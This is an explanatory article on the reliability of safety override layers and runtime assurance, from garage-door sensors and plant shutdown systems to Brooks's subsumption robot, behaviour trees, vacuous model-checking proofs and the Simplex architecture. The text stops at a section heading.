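# Reliability of fixed override layers whose trigger conditions may never occur

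## What an override layer is and what it depends on

An override layer is a part of a control system that takes over from the normal controller when a particular condition arises. A motorised garage door has one. Normally, the motor lowers the door when somebody presses a button. An electric eye near the ground, typically a light beam with a receiver on the far side of the doorway, covers the gap under the door. If a child or a dog breaks the beam while the door is coming down, the opener stops closing the door and raises it. Most openers on the US market use an electric eye, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Automatic Residential Garage Door Operators* (2018), and every opener must also have a built-in mechanism that can reverse a moving door within two seconds.

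The *trigger condition* is the test, computed from sensor data, that decides whether the layer acts. For the garage door, the condition is a broken beam while the door is closing. The *monitor* is the component that reads the sensor and evaluates the test. *Arbitration* is the rule that decides which command reaches the motor when commands conflict. In a garage door, "open" takes priority over "close". The *backup controller* runs the machine once the layer takes control. It can be very simple, and this one only raises the door. A *demand* is a real situation in which the layer ought to act, whether or not any sensor detects it. For example, a cat lying flat on the floor below the beam is a demand even though the sensor doesn't detect it.

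Other industries build the same arrangement under other names. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it for aircraft, road vehicles and spacecraft, and calls it *runtime assurance*. A monitor and a backup controller keep the system safe while a controller that nobody has fully verified handles normal operation. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) divides the version used in oil, gas and chemical plants into sensors, a logic solver that evaluates the test, and final elements such as valves and pumps.

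### The five-step chain

For the layer to prevent harm, five things have to happen in order:

1. A demand arises.
2. A sensor registers it.
3. The monitor's test comes out true.
4. Arbitration gives the layer control.
5. The backup controller acts, effectively and in time.

One of Lundteigen's examples, a shutdown function on a pressurised tank, shows how these steps work in hardware. A dedicated transmitter measures the pressure and sends the reading to the logic solver, which compares it with a "high-high" threshold set above the ordinary alarm threshold. When the reading exceeds the high-high threshold, the logic solver switches off the signal to a small solenoid valve, and the main shutdown valve closes. The plant's separate emergency system can close the same valve through its own solenoid, even when the shutdown function's solenoid fails.

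Each step can fail in its own way. Dirt can block the thin pipe between the tank and the transmitter, so that the transmitter keeps measuring the old pressure after the pressure in the tank has changed. A technician can enter the wrong threshold, or the valve can stick. A layer's priority affects only step 4, so even a layer with absolute priority does nothing if the pipe to the transmitter is blocked.

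Some invented but plausible numbers show how the steps combine. Suppose the sensors register 95 percent of demands early enough for the layer to act. That share is the layer's *sensor coverage*. Suppose that once they have done so, the logic (the monitor's test and the arbitration together) works 99.9 percent of the time, and that once the layer has control, the backup controller succeeds 99 percent of the time. Then

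P(success given a demand) = 0.95 × 0.999 × 0.99 ≈ 0.940

and the layer fails on about 6.0 percent of demands, or one in seventeen. Now make the logic perfect. The product becomes 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405, and the layer still fails on about 5.95 percent. If the designers leave the logic alone and make the coverage perfect, failures drop to 1.1 percent.

These rates can be multiplied only because each is conditional on the step before it. A valve that closes 99 times in 100 on a workshop bench may do worse in a real fire, because the fire that requires it to close can also burn through its cable. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, therefore expects a protective system to withstand the effects of the hazard it guards against, and lists fire protection for cables among the measures.

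The weakest link varies from system to system. In process plants, HSE finds that the actuators (the valves and switches at the end of the chain) are frequently the least reliable part. If the last link is a person who must respond to an alarm, HSE typically assumes that the person fails to take the correct action on one demand in ten. It allows a figure of one in a hundred only where designers have taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training.

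Reliability figures for the equipment can leave out detector coverage. A working gas detector won't detect a leak if the wind carries the gas away from it. Lundteigen notes that placing detectors well takes simulations or experiments, since wind direction, air currents and nearby equipment all change where a gas cloud goes. In *Performance-based Fire and Gas Systems Engineering Handbook*, Bryan, Smith and Mitchell conclude that a reliability target for the instruments is not enough for a fire and gas system, and that engineers should also quantify and validate detector coverage. They add that even a well-designed system may miss some fires and gas releases.

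### Why a layer may never have fired

Many override layers are rarely triggered. Lundteigen describes a "low-demand" class of safety functions, which are needed once a year or less on average. Car airbags belong to this class, and most never inflate. The log of such a layer may show no activations after ten years.

That log has at least three possible explanations. Perhaps no demand ever arose. Perhaps the sensors missed one, and harm was avoided because a person stepped in, another safeguard worked, or luck intervened. Or the layer may have been unable to act because somebody had switched it off or a wire had come loose. In engineering, an *inhibit* is a deliberate rule that stops a layer from acting in stated circumstances, and a *dormant failure* is a fault that stays unnoticed until a test or a demand exposes it.

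An owner can learn little from a silent log about whether the layer works. Suppose the layer from the worked example faces a demand in one year out of a hundred and never activates without one. If the layer is sound, the chance that it stays silent for ten years is about 91 percent. If its wire is cut, it is certain to stay silent. An owner who initially put the chance of a cut wire at 50 percent should therefore raise it only to about 52 percent after ten silent years.

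Separating the three explanations requires evidence from outside the log, such as an independent record of demands or a test. HSE asks for tests of the whole chain, end to end, at suitable intervals and under the conditions that would hold in a real emergency. But Lundteigen reports that plants do not typically test a complete function at once, because doing so interferes with production. To test a pressure transmitter, for instance, technicians shut it off from the process, and control room operators inhibit the function's output so that the plant keeps running. An accumulator, a vessel of stored pressure, then raises the pressure in the transmitter's tubing to the threshold, and the operators check that the logic solver registers the correct reading. The layer is out of action during the test, and it stays out of action afterwards if somebody forgets to reopen the isolating valve or lift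 the inhibit. HSE therefore wants written procedures for returning sensors to service and verifying that they are back. The international standard IEC 61508, as Lundteigen explains it, also requires plants to track every temporary bypass.

Household smoke alarms offer rare reliability statistics because fires leave evidence even when the alarm fails. A smoke alarm only warns people and controls nothing, so it is not an override layer, but the early steps of the chain are the same. In US home fires large enough to set off an alarm, mains-wired alarms operated 94 percent of the time and battery alarms 81 percent, according to the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) report *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*. Missing or disconnected batteries accounted for 46 percent of the failures, and dead batteries for another 24 percent, according to an NFPA fact sheet. The operating rates may somewhat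 understate the alarms' reliability, since a household that hears one early and puts out a small fire may never report the fire. Before a fire, the absence of past alarms would not have distinguished homes with dead units from homes with working ones.

### Missed triggers and false triggers

An override layer can fail by not acting on a demand (a *missed trigger*) or by activating when there is no demand (a *false trigger*), as when a drifting leaf sends the garage door back up. With a given sensor, designers can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other, because a more sensitive threshold catches more real demands but also causes more false triggers.

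The right balance between missed and false triggers depends on how much harm each does. Hobbs and colleagues compare elevator doors with aircraft systems that can take control from the pilot. An elevator door that fails to detect a person in its path can injure that person, while one that reopens unnecessarily delays passengers by a few seconds, so designers should make missed triggers very rare and tolerate false ones. An aircraft system that takes control without cause interrupts the whole mission, so the tolerable rate of false triggers is very low. Some false triggers are also dangerous, as in Lundteigen's example of an airbag that inflates during ordinary driving and causes the driver to lose control.

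False triggers can also lead to missed ones when people disable the system. In the NFPA fact sheet, nuisance alarms were the leading reason smoke alarms had been disconnected. If a household removes the battery because burnt toast keeps setting off the alarm, the alarm will not sound in a real fire, perhaps years later. Laboratory measurements of sensor coverage do not include this effect, so they can be well above the coverage the layer achieves in use.

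A false trigger shows that the monitor, the arbitration and the motor were all working at that moment, so the layer was not disconnected. The sensors might still fail to register a real demand.

### Triggers that act when a signal stops

Some triggers activate the layer only when a signal arrives. A fire detector of this kind sends a message when it detects smoke. If its cable breaks, the monitor receives no message, just as when there is no fire, and the layer does nothing.

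Designers can instead make the layer act when a regular signal stops. In Lundteigen's tank example, the logic solver closes the valve by switching a signal off. A spring can close a shutdown valve whenever power is lost, so a power cut or a severed wire has the same effect as a real demand. HSE calls this principle "de-energise to trip". Software can use it too. Components send a periodic "heartbeat" message, and in the checks that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the monitor treats a missing heartbeat as a fault.

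Garage door openers combine several safeguards. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety Standard for Automatic Residential Garage Door Operators* (2015) requires the opener to check at least once in every closing cycle that its secondary sensor, including the wiring, is present and working. If the check fails, a closing door must open again, and an open door may come down no more than a foot. Manufacturers may instead let the door close only while somebody holds down a button, with the door going back up when they let go. The opener must also raise the door if it has not reached the floor within 30 seconds of starting to close, even if no sensor has detected an obstacle.

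This design turns many dormant failures into visible nuisances, but it also causes more false triggers. Lundteigen treats the extra unplanned stops as a drawback of putting safety ahead of production. The design also requires a safe state to fall into. A garage door can stay open and a refinery can usually shut down, but a nuclear plant must keep its cooling water running, and an aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches an airport. Where a device cannot drop into a safe state, designers have to provide spare power and communication lines so that it keeps working.

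A heartbeat shows that the sender is running but not whether its readings are right. Engineers add "reasonableness checks", which reject values outside a plausible range. These catch a transmitter that drops to zero but miss one that has frozen at a normal pressure. HSE recommends comparing the protective sensor's reading with the control system's measurement of the same quantity, which can expose a frozen sensor unless both have failed together.

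### Why designers put fixed layers over controllers they cannot verify

Override layers are appealing despite all these ways to fail because the normal controller is difficult to verify. In commercial aviation, designers must show that strict safety limits hold under any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. Nobody can prove a human pilot safe to that standard, and Hobbs and colleagues observe that neural-network controllers are often too complex for rigorous guarantees.

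A fixed layer is much smaller to check than the normal controller. It only passes or replaces that controller's commands, regardless of how the controller works internally. Verification therefore gets no harder as the normal controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it each time they update that controller. Hobbs and colleagues define an "assured" mechanism as one that keeps the whole system safe for all time, whichever normal controller is used. They still advise against using the layer as a substitute for having some confidence in that controller.

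The layer is a function that takes the state of the system, *x*, and the normal controller's proposed command, and returns the command that reaches the machine. The proof behind its guarantee takes *x* as given, but in a real machine the layer has only the sensors' estimate of *x* and a mathematical model of how the machine will respond. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from the model no longer hold when the real system deviates significantly from it, and they discuss extensions that build a margin of uncertainty into the calculation. Such a margin covers errors up to the size the designers allowed for, but not an obstacle that no sensor registers. In the worked example, the layer would still fail on 5 percent of demands even if a proof raised the reliability of both the logic and the backup controller to 100 percent.

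## Brooks's 1986 mobile robot and what a fixed priority order guarantees

A fixed priority order is the simplest kind of arbitration. When two commands conflict, the same one always takes effect. A well-known early example is the *subsumption architecture*, which Brooks (1986) described in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*. It controlled a wheeled robot at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the mid-1980s. The robot was about 17 inches across and 30 inches tall, with a ring of twelve sonar range sensors and two cameras. A separate computer, connected by a slow radio link, did most of its processing.

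### Why collision avoidance was the lowest layer

Robot builders of the time usually divided a control system into a chain of stages for sensing, modelling the world, planning, and carrying out the plan. Every stage had to exist before the robot could run. Brooks divided the system by behaviour instead. Level 0 keeps the robot from touching anything, level 1 makes it wander, and level 2 sends it towards distant places that look reachable. He planned levels up to 7, where the robot would reason about how objects behave and change its plans accordingly. Brooks built and debugged level 0 first and never altered it. Each new layer can read data from the layers below and replace the data on their internal connections, while the lower layers keep running.

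A "higher" layer is therefore one that was built later and is more specific, not one that is more important for safety. When a higher layer and the collision-avoidance layer send commands down the same line, the higher layer's command takes priority, whereas in a garage door the protective command does. In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, a review of robot control designs, Gat quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley, who had worked with subsumption and found that the low level should sometimes override the higher ones.

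### Suppression and inhibition

Each layer consists of small modules connected by "wires" that carry messages. A module is a finite state machine, a program that is always in one of a few named states and changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. The modules run asynchronously and share no memory, and receivers do not confirm that messages have arrived. Each input line holds only the latest message, so a new message overwrites any that the module has not yet read. Brooks reports that messages get lost quite often.

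One module can override another in two ways. In *suppression*, an extra wire joins the second module's input, and a message on that wire blocks and replaces the usual input messages for a fixed time. In *inhibition*, the extra wire joins the second module's output, and a message on it blocks the output messages for a fixed time without replacing them. In both cases, the blocked messages are permanently lost.

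The fixed time is the *time constant* of the connection. If it is too short, a command from the lower layer gets through between two commands from the higher one. If it is too long, the lower layer stays blocked after the higher one has stopped sending commands. Designers find the value by experiment, according to *Control Arbitration*, an MIT robotics lecture (O'Reilly, 2005). A message's contents have no effect on the connection, so an urgent command from the lower layer is blocked like any other. The 1986 paper gives the robot's main suppression a time constant of 20.0, while Brooks's 1985 memo of the same title gives 1.5, both presumably in seconds.

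### From a sonar echo to the motors

Three modules produce an emergency stop. The Sonar module takes the twelve readings, discards invalid ones and turns the rest into a map of the obstacles around the robot. Collide checks the map and sends a message on a "halt" line if something is directly ahead. Forward drives the robot and stops it if a halt message arrives while the robot is moving. Collide is the monitor, and the backup controller only has to stop the robot. Collide also sends halt messages when the robot is standing still, but they have no effect then.

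A second path moves the robot away from objects. A module called Feelforce treats each detected point as the source of a repulsive force that weakens with the square of the distance, and adds up these forces. If the total is large enough, Runaway sends a command to Turn, which rotates the robot on the spot and then passes the command to Forward.

Level 1 adds two more modules, Wander and Avoid. Wander proposes a new heading about every ten seconds. Avoid treats that heading as a pull, combines it with the repulsion from Feelforce, and sends the result to Turn, where it suppresses the command from Runaway. If Wander proposes a heading that passes close to a chair, Runaway alone would make the robot back away from the chair. Avoid instead sends Turn a heading that points roughly where Wander proposed but bends around the chair.

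This replacement does little harm as long as Avoid has current information about the same obstacles. In the printed code, however, Avoid computes a command only after both a new force reading and a new heading have arrived, and the suppression outlasts the command that caused it. If somebody walks up to the robot in the meantime, Runaway's command to retreat does not reach Turn. The halt line stays open, but it can only stop the robot from driving forward, not move it out of the way.

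The 1985 memo contains two modules that deliberately switched off protection, which makes them early examples of an inhibit. One, Grabber, took control of the motors when a new goal arrived, and Brooks notes that it left the robot unable to avoid approaching objects for two seconds. The other, Straighten, blocked the collision reflex while it turned the robot to its final orientation, because Collide might otherwise have reacted to obstacles that the robot was only rotating past. The aim was to prevent false triggers, but for a short period the robot would not have responded to a real demand. Neither module appears in the 1986 design.

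### What the tests covered

Brooks first tested the system on a simulated robot whose movements had errors of up to 5 percent and whose sonar beams could bounce off several walls. He then tested it on the real robot, which wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours without hitting anything. With only the avoidance layer (level 0) running, the robot settled in an open space until something approached, and two people could herd it through doors and between rows of disk drives. The avoidance layer was therefore triggered many times, unlike a protective device whose log shows no activations.

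The evidence is still thin. Brooks remarks that the moving obstacles had been careful to move slowly, and concedes that a fast object or a very cluttered room might cause a collision. The trial was also short. If it lasted five hours and collisions happen at random at a steady average rate, a robot that averages one collision every 100 minutes would still have about a one in twenty chance of finishing without any.

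Brooks acknowledges several gaps. One is that Turn ignores any new heading while the robot is carrying out a movement, so a command to flee can be lost. As O'Reilly explains, a subsumption module keeps sending its command for as long as its trigger holds, which makes up for some of these losses. If Forward misses one halt message, another should follow.

Repetition does not help when the sensors fail to register the obstacle. Brooks planned to fit feelers that would detect objects at ground level about six inches from the base, but had not yet done so. Sonar can also miss a smooth wall, because a beam that strikes it at an angle can glance off and return no useful echo. Gat notes that robots of this kind sometimes hit obstacles for that reason, and suggests giving them some memory, because a wall detected a moment ago is probably still there even if the sonar no longer detects it.

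One of the robot's triggers was idleness rather than a detected obstacle. At level 2, a sonar error could make the robot choose a goal behind a wall. The robot then drove toward the wall until the pull of the goal and the repulsion of the wall nearly cancelled out. The Avoid module ignored any force that would produce less than a second of movement, so it sent no command and the robot stood still. After a few seconds of idleness, a module called Whenlook blocked wandering, reset the path planner and started a search for another corridor of free space.

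This timer works regardless of what caused the standstill, much as a garage door opener's 30-second limit works without a sensor to detect the obstacle. But the corridor search in the tests used the same sonars, so the robot could repeat the mistake.

### The guarantee of an ordered rule list

Fixed priorities are easier to reason about than changing ones. O'Reilly warns that variable priorities make it hard to predict the robot's behaviour from the code, and that the order may form a cycle. Even with fixed priorities, timers and lost messages make Brooks's network hard to analyse. The underlying idea is easier to study as an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action.

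Every *T* seconds, the controller reads its sensors once to get the *sensed state*. It tests the conditions from the top of the list down and carries out the action of the first one that is true. The testing takes at most *d* seconds. This guarantees that if a rule's condition becomes true of the sensed state and stays true for at least *T* seconds, while every condition above it stays false, the rule's action starts within *T* + *d* seconds.

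The proof takes two lines:

1. Readings are at most *T* seconds apart, so the controller takes one while the rule's condition is true and all those above it are false.
2. On that reading, the controller passes over the rules above and stops at this one, so its action starts at most *d* seconds later.

The top rule has no conditions above it, so nothing in the list can delay it. Lower rules have a weaker guarantee, even if they also deal with emergencies. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) examines an example from earlier work in which a Mars rover is required to hibernate whenever there is a storm. A *model checker*, a program that explores every state a model of a system can reach, showed that the requirement was false, because the rover's response to low power takes precedence over hibernation.

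This proof, too, takes the sensed state as given. If a sonar beam glances off a wall half a metre ahead, the sensed state contains open space. The top condition, "obstacle ahead", is then false, so the controller moves down the list and drives on. The robot hits the wall even though the controller has followed its rules and the guarantee still holds. Changing the order of the rules would not help, because every condition depends on the same faulty reading.

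The guarantee also doesn't cover a condition that is true only briefly. Suppose a controller reads its sensors every half second and a ball crosses in front of the robot for a fifth of a second. If the timing is random, the chance that a reading catches the ball is 0.2 / 0.5, or 40 percent, so the controller misses it 60 percent of the time, although the sensors could have detected it. Brooks's network can lose information in the same way, when a message reaches a module but a newer one overwrites it before the module reads it.

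Designers can shorten *T*, but the guarantee still covers only the start of the action. A robot moving at half a metre per second travels five centimetres in a tenth of a second, and proving that it stops before the wall also requires a model of its physical motion.

### Teleo-reactive programs

Nilsson, in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*, turned the ordered list into a small programming language in 1994. "Teleo" refers to a goal and "reactive" to changing circumstances. A program for driving to a given point has three rules:

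1. If the robot is at the point, do nothing.
2. If it is facing the point, move forward.
3. Otherwise, rotate.

The controller keeps evaluating all the conditions, and an action continues only while its condition is the first true one. If somebody knocks the robot off course, the second condition becomes false and the robot rotates until it faces the point again. The goal condition is at the top of the list, where an override layer would have the danger condition. Nilsson reports that examples of subsumption programs were fairly easy to translate into this form.

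Nilsson calls a program "universal" if each action normally leads to a condition higher up the list and at least one condition is true in every situation. Nilsson argues that such a program always reaches its goal if there are no sensing or execution errors. Nilsson also assumes that events in the world are slow compared with the computation, and recommends the method only when they are. These assumptions exclude the glancing sonar beam and the ball that passes between readings.

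*Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) uses a counterexample to show another gap in Nilsson's argument, which is that an action may make its own condition false before it achieves anything. In an invented example, a robot has to reach a distant room. Its second rule is "if the battery is more than half full, drive to the room", and its third is "otherwise, go back and recharge". The battery could last the whole way, but it drops to half before the robot arrives, so the robot turns back every time. The first true rule acts at every moment, as the ordered list guarantees, but the robot never reaches the room. Colledanchise and Ögren repair the argument with a stronger requirement that each action must lead to a higher condition without making its own condition false on the way.

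For future work, Nilsson suggests keeping automatically generated programs small by having software count how often each condition comes true and erase the parts that are seldom or never used. This is sensible for ordinary tasks but would be dangerous in an override layer, where a rule for a rare emergency would be among the first erased because it had never fired.

### Behaviour trees

A *behaviour tree* arranges conditions and actions in a tree. At regular intervals, called ticks, the controller re-evaluates the tree from its root, and each node returns "success", "failure" or "running". A *fallback* node tries its children in order until one returns success or running. A *sequence* node tries its children in order until one returns failure or running. According to Serbinowska and colleagues, behaviour trees have displaced hand-written state machines across robotics. Part of the reason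 is that they are as modular and readable as state machines, but designers do not have to write out the transitions between states, which grow quadratically with the number of states.

Colledanchise and Ögren prove that a fallback node can reproduce a subsumption order. Their example has three behaviours, from highest priority to lowest: stop if overheated, recharge if needed, and do other tasks. Each behaviour either needs to act or does not, which makes eight combinations. The robot stops in all four where the overheating behaviour needs to act. It recharges in two of the others, does other tasks in one, and does nothing in the last. A teleo-reactive program can also be written as a fallback node, with each condition and its action joined in a sequence.

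They also derive the same limit on reaction time as for the rule list, one tick period plus the time to evaluate the tree. The proof of equivalence treats subsumption as a pure priority order and leaves out lost messages and time constants, so it does not show that Brooks's actual robot would have reacted within that limit.

The limit also depends on the controller rechecking the top conditions at every tick. Some behaviour-tree software offers nodes "with memory", which resume the child that was running instead of starting again from the first. Serbinowska and colleagues recreated a published drone controller that uses such nodes, as closely as their own software allowed, and used a model checker to test whether the drone always starts to land when its battery is critical. They found a sequence in which it does not. The battery became low, and the tree started a navigation branch in response.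 When the battery then became critical, the tree resumed that branch, skipped the battery checks, and never activated the landing action.

The drone's designers had verified the tree with another tool, but their specification had not required any check of the battery. This requirement was easy to specify, but the flaw was found only when somebody specified it. Even a complete verification of this kind has limits, because Serbinowska and colleagues assume that the world does not change during a tick.

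### Triggers that can never hold

The guarantee for an override layer has the form "whenever the trigger holds, the override acts". This is false only if the trigger holds at some point and the override does not act, so it is true if the trigger never holds. Logicians call this *vacuous truth*. For example, if a robot's obstacle sensor is stuck at a reading of three metres, the sentence "whenever the sensed distance is below five centimetres, the robot stops" is true of that robot even if its brakes have been removed.

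The problem is familiar in model checking. A standard example is the property "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which holds in any system that never sends a request. Beer and colleagues gave the first formal treatment in 1997 and reported that typically 20 percent of specifications passed vacuously in the first rounds of formal verification.

Their remedy, *vacuity detection*, tests whether each part of a property makes any difference to the result. Most methods change a part of the property and run the check again. For a stopping rule, the property in the usual notation is

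G (too close → F stopped)

where G means "always" and F means "eventually". Now replace "F stopped" with "false". The new property, G (too close → false), says that the robot is never too close to anything. If the model checker passes this version as well, the trigger does not hold in any reachable state, and the original pass was empty.

Engineers can also have the model checker search for a reachable state in which the trigger holds. If there is one, the checker can return the steps that lead to it, and the engineers can judge whether those steps could happen in practice. This *reachability check* should accompany any proof about an override layer, because a proof that the layer always responds to its trigger also holds if the trigger can never occur.

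Some vacuous passes are harmless. Ben-David and Kupferman observe in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users find many of them highly informative and others meaningless. An override layer's trigger may be unreachable simply because the model assumes a normal controller that never makes a mistake. To test the layer, engineers should let the modelled controller issue any command, including bad ones.

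Vacuity checks are now a standard step in commercial model checkers, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026), but hand-written checks around software agents have no equivalent. Vacuity checks can change results a great deal. In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) had language models write specifications in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems, and ran them through a model checker. On one fixed set of outputs, 10.0 percent counted as correct when any pass was enough, but only 1.7 percent did when a pass had to exercise real behaviour and check a nontrivial property.

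Mathematical proofs can be empty for the same reason. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal version of a published mathematical statement in which two assumptions contradicted each other. Its translation back into ordinary language had seemed faithful, and reviewers found the contradiction only when they examined the proof. The project's software now replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tests whether the proof still works. If it does, the assumptions probably contradict each other.

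Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built a modern counterpart of Brooks's halt line for a four-wheeled robot intended for nuclear inspections. A small safety program reads a laser scanner. Its requirement begins "When the robot detects that an obstacle is within 5cm", and the robot must then stop immediately. The requirement therefore does not cover an obstacle that the scanner misses. The navigation software uses the same scanner, so it would probably miss the obstacle too.

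Benjumea and colleagues used a model checker to show that whenever the safety program has recorded "too close", it eventually records "stopped". They replaced "immediately" with "eventually" because the model checker could not express explicit timing. They also proved that once the safety program has requested a stop, the arbitration component sends only zero-speed commands to the motors.

The first result may be vacuous. In the model-checking code printed in the paper, the simulated environment supplies "stopped" at random and never supplies "too close". Unless another part of the code supplies "too close", the trigger could not hold during the check, and the property would have passed whatever the safety program did. A reachability check would show whether the trigger could hold.

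In physical tests, Benjumea and colleagues moved obstacles in a laboratory while the robot was running, and the robot stopped every time it detected one within the threshold. The trigger condition can therefore occur on the real machine, at least for obstacles like the cones and barrels in that room. Model checking could not have shown this, because a model checker can set "too close" to true without the scanner detecting anything.

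## The Simplex architecture and the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance

A fixed priority order can guarantee that an override starts promptly, but not that it starts early enough. In the *Simplex architecture*, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, the trigger depends on what the backup controller can still do. An unverified controller runs the machine, and a switch transfers control to a verified backup while the backup can still keep the machine safe. A system of this kind now protects F-16 pilots from flying into the ground.

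### An architecture for risky upgrades

Simplex began as a way to change the software of a running factory. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a plant whose research department had found a better process and demonstrated it on a pilot line. The plant never adopted it, because the technician who wrote the control programs had left and the last attempt to modify them had stopped production. Running several copies of the software and following the majority would not have helped, because the old version would outvote a new one installed on a minority of the copies, while a new version installed on a majority would outvote the old one even when a bug made it wrong.

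Sha and colleagues proposed "analytic redundancy". Two controllers may give different outputs as long as both meet the same safety requirements, just as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep passengers alive. A simple, well-understood controller can then back up a complicated new one. All of the new controller's communication with the outside passes through a safety unit, which can lock it out. The safety unit can also have higher processor priority, so that a runaway program cannot use up the computing time it needs.

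Sha and colleagues demonstrated the architecture on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a computer has to keep balanced upright. They invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bugs they liked, and they report that the changes could improve the balancing but not degrade it. The audience was in effect creating demands on the override layer on purpose, so the layer was activated many times. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, later applied the idea to a machine used in semiconductor manufacturing.

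The 1995 design assumes that the machine's state is "observable", meaning that the controllers can work it out from their measurements. Everything below about Simplex depends on some version of that assumption.

### The recoverable region and the switching condition

The *recoverable region* is the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe from then on. A state can be harmless at the moment and still lie outside the region. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time.

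Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, make the definition exact. Let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the state that follows state *s* when the machine carries out command *a*, and let *β*(*s*) be the backup's command in state *s*. The recoverable region *R* is the largest set of states such that

- *R* contains no unsafe state, and
- if *s* is in *R*, then *f*(*s*, *β*(*s*)) is in *R* too.

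A system that starts in *R* and runs under the backup therefore stays in *R* and never becomes unsafe. The size of *R* depends on the backup. If a car's backup can only brake, *R* is smaller than if it can also steer around an obstacle.

Under the *switching condition*, the switch must at each check hand control to the backup controller if the unverified controller's proposed command could take the system out of *R* before the next check. Engineers can test this by simulating one step ahead or by computing every state the system might reach in that step. They can also shrink *R* by the furthest the system can move in one step and switch whenever the system leaves the smaller region. This last method ignores the proposed command, so it causes more false triggers.

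The safety proof shows that the system never leaves *R*. The system starts in *R*, and every command that passes the test keeps it there. If a command fails the test, the backup's command replaces it and also keeps the system in *R*. As with the ordered rule list, the proof takes the state *s* as given.

### How much room a car needs

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at speed *v*. The unverified controller can accelerate at up to *a*, the monitor checks the gap every *t* seconds, and the backup brakes at *b*. In the worst case, the controller accelerates as hard as it can from one check to the next. The car covers *vt* + *at*²/2 in that time and reaches a speed of *v* + *at*, from which it needs (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) to stop. The monitor can leave the unverified controller in charge only if the gap is at least

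*vt* + *at*²/2 + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*).

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with an acceleration of 2 m/s², half a second between checks and braking of 5 m/s², this comes to 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 metres. Braking alone from 20 m/s takes 40 metres, so the wait for the next check adds more than 14 metres. Checking every tenth of a second would reduce the gap to about 42.8 metres.

If the car's sensor has a range of 50 metres and the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the wall may come into range just after a check. By the next check, the car has travelled 10.25 metres and is doing 21 m/s. It needs 44.1 metres to stop but has only 39.75, so it hits the wall at about 6.6 m/s, even though the monitor, the switch and the brakes have all worked as designed. Setting the formula equal to 50 metres gives a speed of about 19.1 m/s, above which the proof no longer holds with this sensor.

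A cautious designer can have the monitor assume there is a wall at the edge of the sensor's range. The backup then brakes whenever the car goes faster than 19.1 m/s, even on an empty road. This protects against walls beyond the sensor's range, but not against a wall 30 metres away that the sensor fails to detect.

The monitor also assumes a fixed braking rate. If wear reduces that rate to 4 m/s², the car needs 65.4 metres, but the monitor still doesn't trigger until the gap has shrunk to 54.35 metres. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that physical failures can change a system's dynamics in this way, so the original Simplex design may no longer work. They propose a version that handles software and physical failures together.

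### NASA's machine-checked proof

In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center proved a rule that covers the whole pattern rather than a single machine. They used PVS, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. Their model combines discrete decisions with continuous motion. Its monitor samples the system at least every *τ* seconds, so it may not detect a change immediately.

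The rule uses three conditions. *S* is the safety property, such as "the car is at least ten metres from the wall". *M* is the condition under which the unverified controller may stay in charge. *G* is a condition that must hold at the handover for the backup to succeed. For any particular system, engineers have to prove that

1. at the start, *S* holds, and so does *M* or *G*;
2. from any safe state, the unverified controller keeps *S* true for as long as *M* held at some point in the last *τ* seconds, and *G* holds whenever *M* does not;
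3. from any state in which *G* holds, the backup keeps *S* true however long it runs.

The rule then guarantees that *S* holds on every run. The unverified controller can remain a black box, apart from any limits the engineers place on it.

This structure also guards against the vacuous proofs that can arise when a trigger never holds. If *M* is always true, the backup never acts, so the engineers have to prove that the unverified controller is safe on its own. They will fail if that controller may accelerate towards a wall.

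Slagel and colleagues applied the rule to a vehicle that starts from rest and must stay a set distance from a wall. The unverified controller may choose any acceleration up to a maximum, and the backup controller brakes at the same maximum rate. They verified the proof in PVS. In doing so, they found that they needed an upper limit on the time between samples, and that the switching condition had to allow for the vehicle's movement in that time.

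The monitor in this model can be late, but it always evaluates *M* correctly because it uses the vehicle's true position and speed, and the wall's location is a known constant. The model has no separate variable for sensor readings, so it cannot represent a measurement error or an undetected wall. On a real vehicle, a blind sensor has the same effect as an *M* that is always true. The rule would exclude such an *M* from the design, but it cannot detect when a blind sensor produces the same effect during driving.

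A follow-up by Slagel, White and colleagues, *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, adds a rule for returning control to the unverified controller and works through three drone examples. In one, a drone meets another head-on and has to move sideways by a distance *D* before they pass. It accelerates sideways at *A*, which takes √(2*D*/*A*) seconds, and the two may approach each other at up to twice the maximum speed *V*. The backup must therefore take over before the gap falls to

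*D* + 2*V*(*τ* + √(2*D*/*A*)).

With invented values of 50 metres for *D*, 4 m/s² for *A*, 20 m/s for *V* and half a second for *τ*, the gap is 270 metres. A sensor buyer can therefore use the proof to calculate how far away the sensor must detect another drone. Testing is needed to establish whether a given sensor can do so at dusk or in rain.

### Black-Box Simplex: checking plans instead of the backup

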